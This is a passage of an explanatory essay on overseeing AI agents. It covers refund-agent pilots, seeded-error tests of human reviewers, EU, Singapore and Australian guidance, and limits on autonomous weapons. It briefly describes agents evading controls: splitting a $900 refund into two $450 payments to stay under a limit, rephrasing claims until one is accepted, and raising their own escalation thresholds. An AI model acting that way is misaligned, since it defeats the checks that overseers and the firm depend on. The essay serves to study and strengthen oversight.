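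In a **replay**, the agents decide last month's requests again, and software compares the results with the records. This gives the firm up to 300,000 realistic cases at little cost. But the clerks' recorded decisions weren't always right, and if an agent asks a customer something the clerk didn't, the replay can't supply the customer's answer.

**Running without effect.** The agents decide today's requests alongside the clerks, but only the clerks' decisions count. Suppose the clerks are right 97% of the time and the agents 98%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about

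10,000 × (0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) ≈ 490

requests a day, and people can study a sample of those to see who was right. On about six requests both will be wrong, and the comparison won't reveal it. The number will be higher if the clerks and the agents misread the same rule. Fraudsters also have no reason to change their behaviour until the agents start paying.

Finally, the agents take over a small share of the real work. IMDA suggests limiting the users, the tools or the connected systems at first. Singapore's government technology agency did all three when it introduced two coding agents in October 2025. Only its own employees could use them, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. Developers in other agencies will get access next, followed by contractors.

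A pilot can be too small to show how the group behaves. If the refund agents handle 1% of requests, or 100 a day, a fault that affects one request in 1,000 will appear about once every ten days. On average, the pilot would also receive fewer than one of the fraudster's 80 claims, so the lead agent would have no pattern to find.

Close supervision can also mislead the firm, because extra oversight during a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less closely (*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). Three reviewers can easily read all 100 decisions in the pilot, but at full scale they would see only 120 escalated requests and 50 random ones out of 10,000. Before expanding, the firm should give reviewers only the one or two cases in a hundred that they would see at full scale. Someone else can check the rest during the 24-hour hold,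 before any money leaves.

### Testing the reviewers with seeded errors

Airports test their baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and recording who notices. The refund firm can test its reviewers in a similar way. Over five days, software adds 50 requests with known errors to the reviewers' queue, ten a day, without marking them as tests. It withdraws each request after the review so that no money moves. It also keeps the requests out of any record the agents can read, since agents may copy what they find there.

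If the reviewers catch 35 of the 50, the estimate is 70%. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With *n* errors, a share *s* caught and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which gives roughly 56% to 81%. Narrowing this to about five points either side would take some 320 seeded errors, or more than a month at ten a day. Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. One who caught 12 of 17 could have a true rate anywhere from 47% to 87%, so the firm shouldn't rank its staff on a week's results.

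This estimate is the *d* in the basic rule for escalation. For a $60 refund, the threshold is 12% if *d* is 70%, 15% if it is 56% and 10% if it is 81%. The firm should keep 12%, because the saving from a review is proportional to *d*, so the average saving depends on the average value of *d* and not on the width of the interval. An error in the estimate would also cost little. If reviewers catch only 56%, reviewing a refund right at the 12% threshold costs about $1 more than it saves.

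The lower end of the interval matters when the firm relies on reviewers to prevent something serious. If ten dangerous requests reach them, it should plan for four or five to get through, not three. A lower *d* raises the formula's threshold and sends fewer requests to review, which is sensible for a $60 refund but can be misleading when a mistake could put someone in danger. In those cases, reviewers missing errors is a reason to block the action or take the tool away from the agents.

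The interval accounts only for chance, not for a badly chosen set of seeded errors. In an earlier example, reviewers corrected 90% of receipt errors and 10% of errors about damaged parcels. If three quarters of the seeded errors involve receipts, those reviewers will correct 70% of the seeded errors. If real errors are split evenly between the two types, they will correct only 50% of them. The seeded errors should therefore match the mix that random checks find in ordinary work.

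Reid and colleagues also recommend comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what people catch when they have plenty of time. If reviewers miss 15 of 50 problems under a normal workload and unhurried reviewers miss only five, the workload probably explains ten of the misses. Catching the other five may require better records or training.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agents, since a low rate may mean that the reviewers approve everything. This rate is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Of the 120 flagged requests for large refunds, 30 are wrong and reviewers correct 21, so they overrule 17.5%. The rate would halve if the agents made half as many mistakes or if the reviewers caught half as many, and seeded errors can help distinguish the two causes.

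### How settings go stale

A new model is the most obvious reason to test again. Even if it is better at the task, an existing threshold may work less well with it, for example if it underrates its work where the old model overrated it. IMDA lists four kinds of trigger for a review: technical changes such as a new model or tool, changes in the business or its surroundings, worsening or unusual performance, and new regulations.

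The cases can change even if the firm does nothing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers becomes a different system once customers send their own agents. A person who is refused may give up, but an agent might rephrase the claim fifty times until an instance accepts it. The firm would learn little about that behavior from tests with simulated people.

Agents may also adapt to the limits, especially if they keep notes or can see which requests went through. If the payment software rejects a $900 refund because of the $500 limit, an agent might split it into two payments of $450, which would both pass. The firm can look for refunds that cluster just below the limit, and software can add up all payments for each order. Fraudsters also adapt to limits, so a cluster doesn't show whether they or the agents caused it.

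The reviewers also change. They get tired, leave, or learn what seeded errors usually look like. The 70% estimate therefore needs a date and a plan for renewing it, even if the agents stay the same.

### Who may change a setting, and on what evidence

Approval is difficult because an assessor normally signs off a list of everything a system will do, and nobody can write that list for an agent with a broad task. According to Reid and colleagues, many systems never get past the experimental stage for this reason, and firms usually respond by narrowing what the agents can do. They raise the idea of treating an agent more like an apprentice that gains authority as evidence accumulates. But an organisation can't punish an AI system or hold it accountable, so a person has to answer for each decision to give it more authority.

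Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, makes that decision separately for each kind of IT request. It asks how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agents handle 60% of requests by themselves, with an audit every two weeks, and need an engineer's approval for another 30%. They don't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says it will reconsider some of those once better safeguards have proved effective in real use.

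The refund firm might want to raise its $500 limit to $1,000. For a $1,000 refund, a $5 review pays for itself only if reviewers correct an error in more than 0.5% of cases. The firm can count these corrections directly, and if it finds none in about 600 reviews, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%. It doesn't need to know *d* for this test, because a review prevents a loss only when the reviewer corrects an error.

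Those 600 reviews took place while fraudsters knew a person would look at every large claim. After raising the limit, the firm should continue to check a random sample of the newly exempt refunds. It could also raise the limit for four of the forty instances first and compare their approvals and escalations with those of the other 36. The firm can tell what caused a difference if it changes one setting at a time, and it can go back quickly if it keeps the old value on record.

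Tightening a setting takes less evidence than loosening one, since one serious incident can justify it. But a lower limit could send reviewers more refunds than they have time for. Holding some payments or removing a tool would be safer until the firm has found the cause of the incident.

The agents shouldn't change these settings. An agent that could raise its own escalation threshold could close more requests without asking anyone, and it would have to base that change on the same confidence estimates that the threshold exists to guard against.

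A team that managers judge by its output has a similar conflict of interest. If it stopped reviewing the 120 flagged large refunds, it would save 12 hours of reviewers' time, or $600 a day, and its figures would improve at once. The firm would lose another $4,200 a day, but much of that might appear weeks later in another department's accounts. Reid and colleagues recommend an old rule from human organisations that nobody can both start and approve an important action. The team should propose changes because it knows the work best, and someone who answers for the losses should approve them. Anyone on duty should still be able to stop payments immediately.

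### What official rules ask

The European Union has the most demanding of these rules, but they don't apply yet. *Article 14* of its AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, so choosing good settings in advance is not enough. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

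The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed these duties. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A firm that replaces the model in an old hiring system may therefore need legal advice as well as new tests.

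An ordinary refund service probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. A firm that does have to comply could use seeded errors as evidence that its oversight works, but it would still have to defend the 70% figure.

Singapore's framework is guidance, not law; IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The framework asks organisations to define which actions need a person's approval, audit whether the approvals still work, test agents separately and together, and deny actions by default if the approval system fails. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement of the first version by the digital ministry (MDDI), noted that IMDA was still developing guidelines for testing agents.

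The report by Reid and colleagues has less official force. Australia's industry department commissioned and published it on 10 August 2026, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything. It is more specific than Article 14 about what to do. For example, it calls for a cap on each reviewer's workload and for someone to be accountable for each agent.

### Autonomous weapons

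Human decisions matter most when nobody can correct them afterwards. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force without human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a general description of a target. The person who launches it chooses that description but may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where.

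In 2021 the Red Cross proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, allowing their use only where there are no civilians, and requiring human supervisors who can intervene in time.

The effects of these limits multiply, as an invented example shows. Suppose a weapon that searches for military vehicles mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. If it searches 20 square kilometres for half an hour and meets five civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, it examines 50, so the expected number of mistakes is 0.05. If it searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours, it examines 5,000, and the expected number is five. Sending forty such weapons to different places would raise it to 200. The commander's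 knowledge of the area is also less reliable after ten hours than after thirty minutes.

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is more flexible. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each target. Weapons must work as intended in realistic tests. They must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or ask for instructions. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and before deployment. After a change to a weapon, testers must check that its safety features still work.

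The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. Experts have two years to write the text. Governments haven't decided whether it will be binding, and Russia opposes a binding text. The United States had suggested spending five years on a non-binding agreement.

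Some people argue that limits set in advance can amount to human control, since commanders have long used weapons they can't recall. The person who chooses an artillery shell's target and when to fire it is responsible for the result, even though nobody steers the shell afterwards. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so they have to decide beforehand what the defences will shoot at. Approving each strike can also be a formality, because a tired operator facing a stream of proposed targets might do little better than the testers in Anthropic's study, who let most dangerous commands through. A weapon that software confines to a small area for ten minutes may be under firmer control than one whose operator approves every proposed target.

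Their opponents reply that a gunner knows what the shell is aimed at, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon knows only a description of the target. The laws of war require judgements about particular circumstances, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A school bus may stop beside a tank after launch, and limits on area or time don't prevent that. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, which deals with surveillance, observes that people's goals are largely qualitative while a machine needs a quantity to optimise. "Avoid excessive harm" is hard to turn into such a quantity. Swarms add to the problem because limits on each weapon don't determine what the group will do together. An enemy who learns the target description can also exploit it with decoys.

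Both sides could accept that control depends on how well the person who sets the limits can foresee what the weapon will meet. A commander can foresee most of what a defence system will meet if it fires only at incoming missiles, over open sea and for a few minutes. When a swarm searches a town for vehicles all day, its commander can foresee so little that they can't be said to have decided on any particular attack. Limits alone would not be enough under the Red Cross proposal, which also calls for supervision and the power to intervene. Those are hardest to provide where radio links fail, and the ability to operate without such links is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomous weapons.
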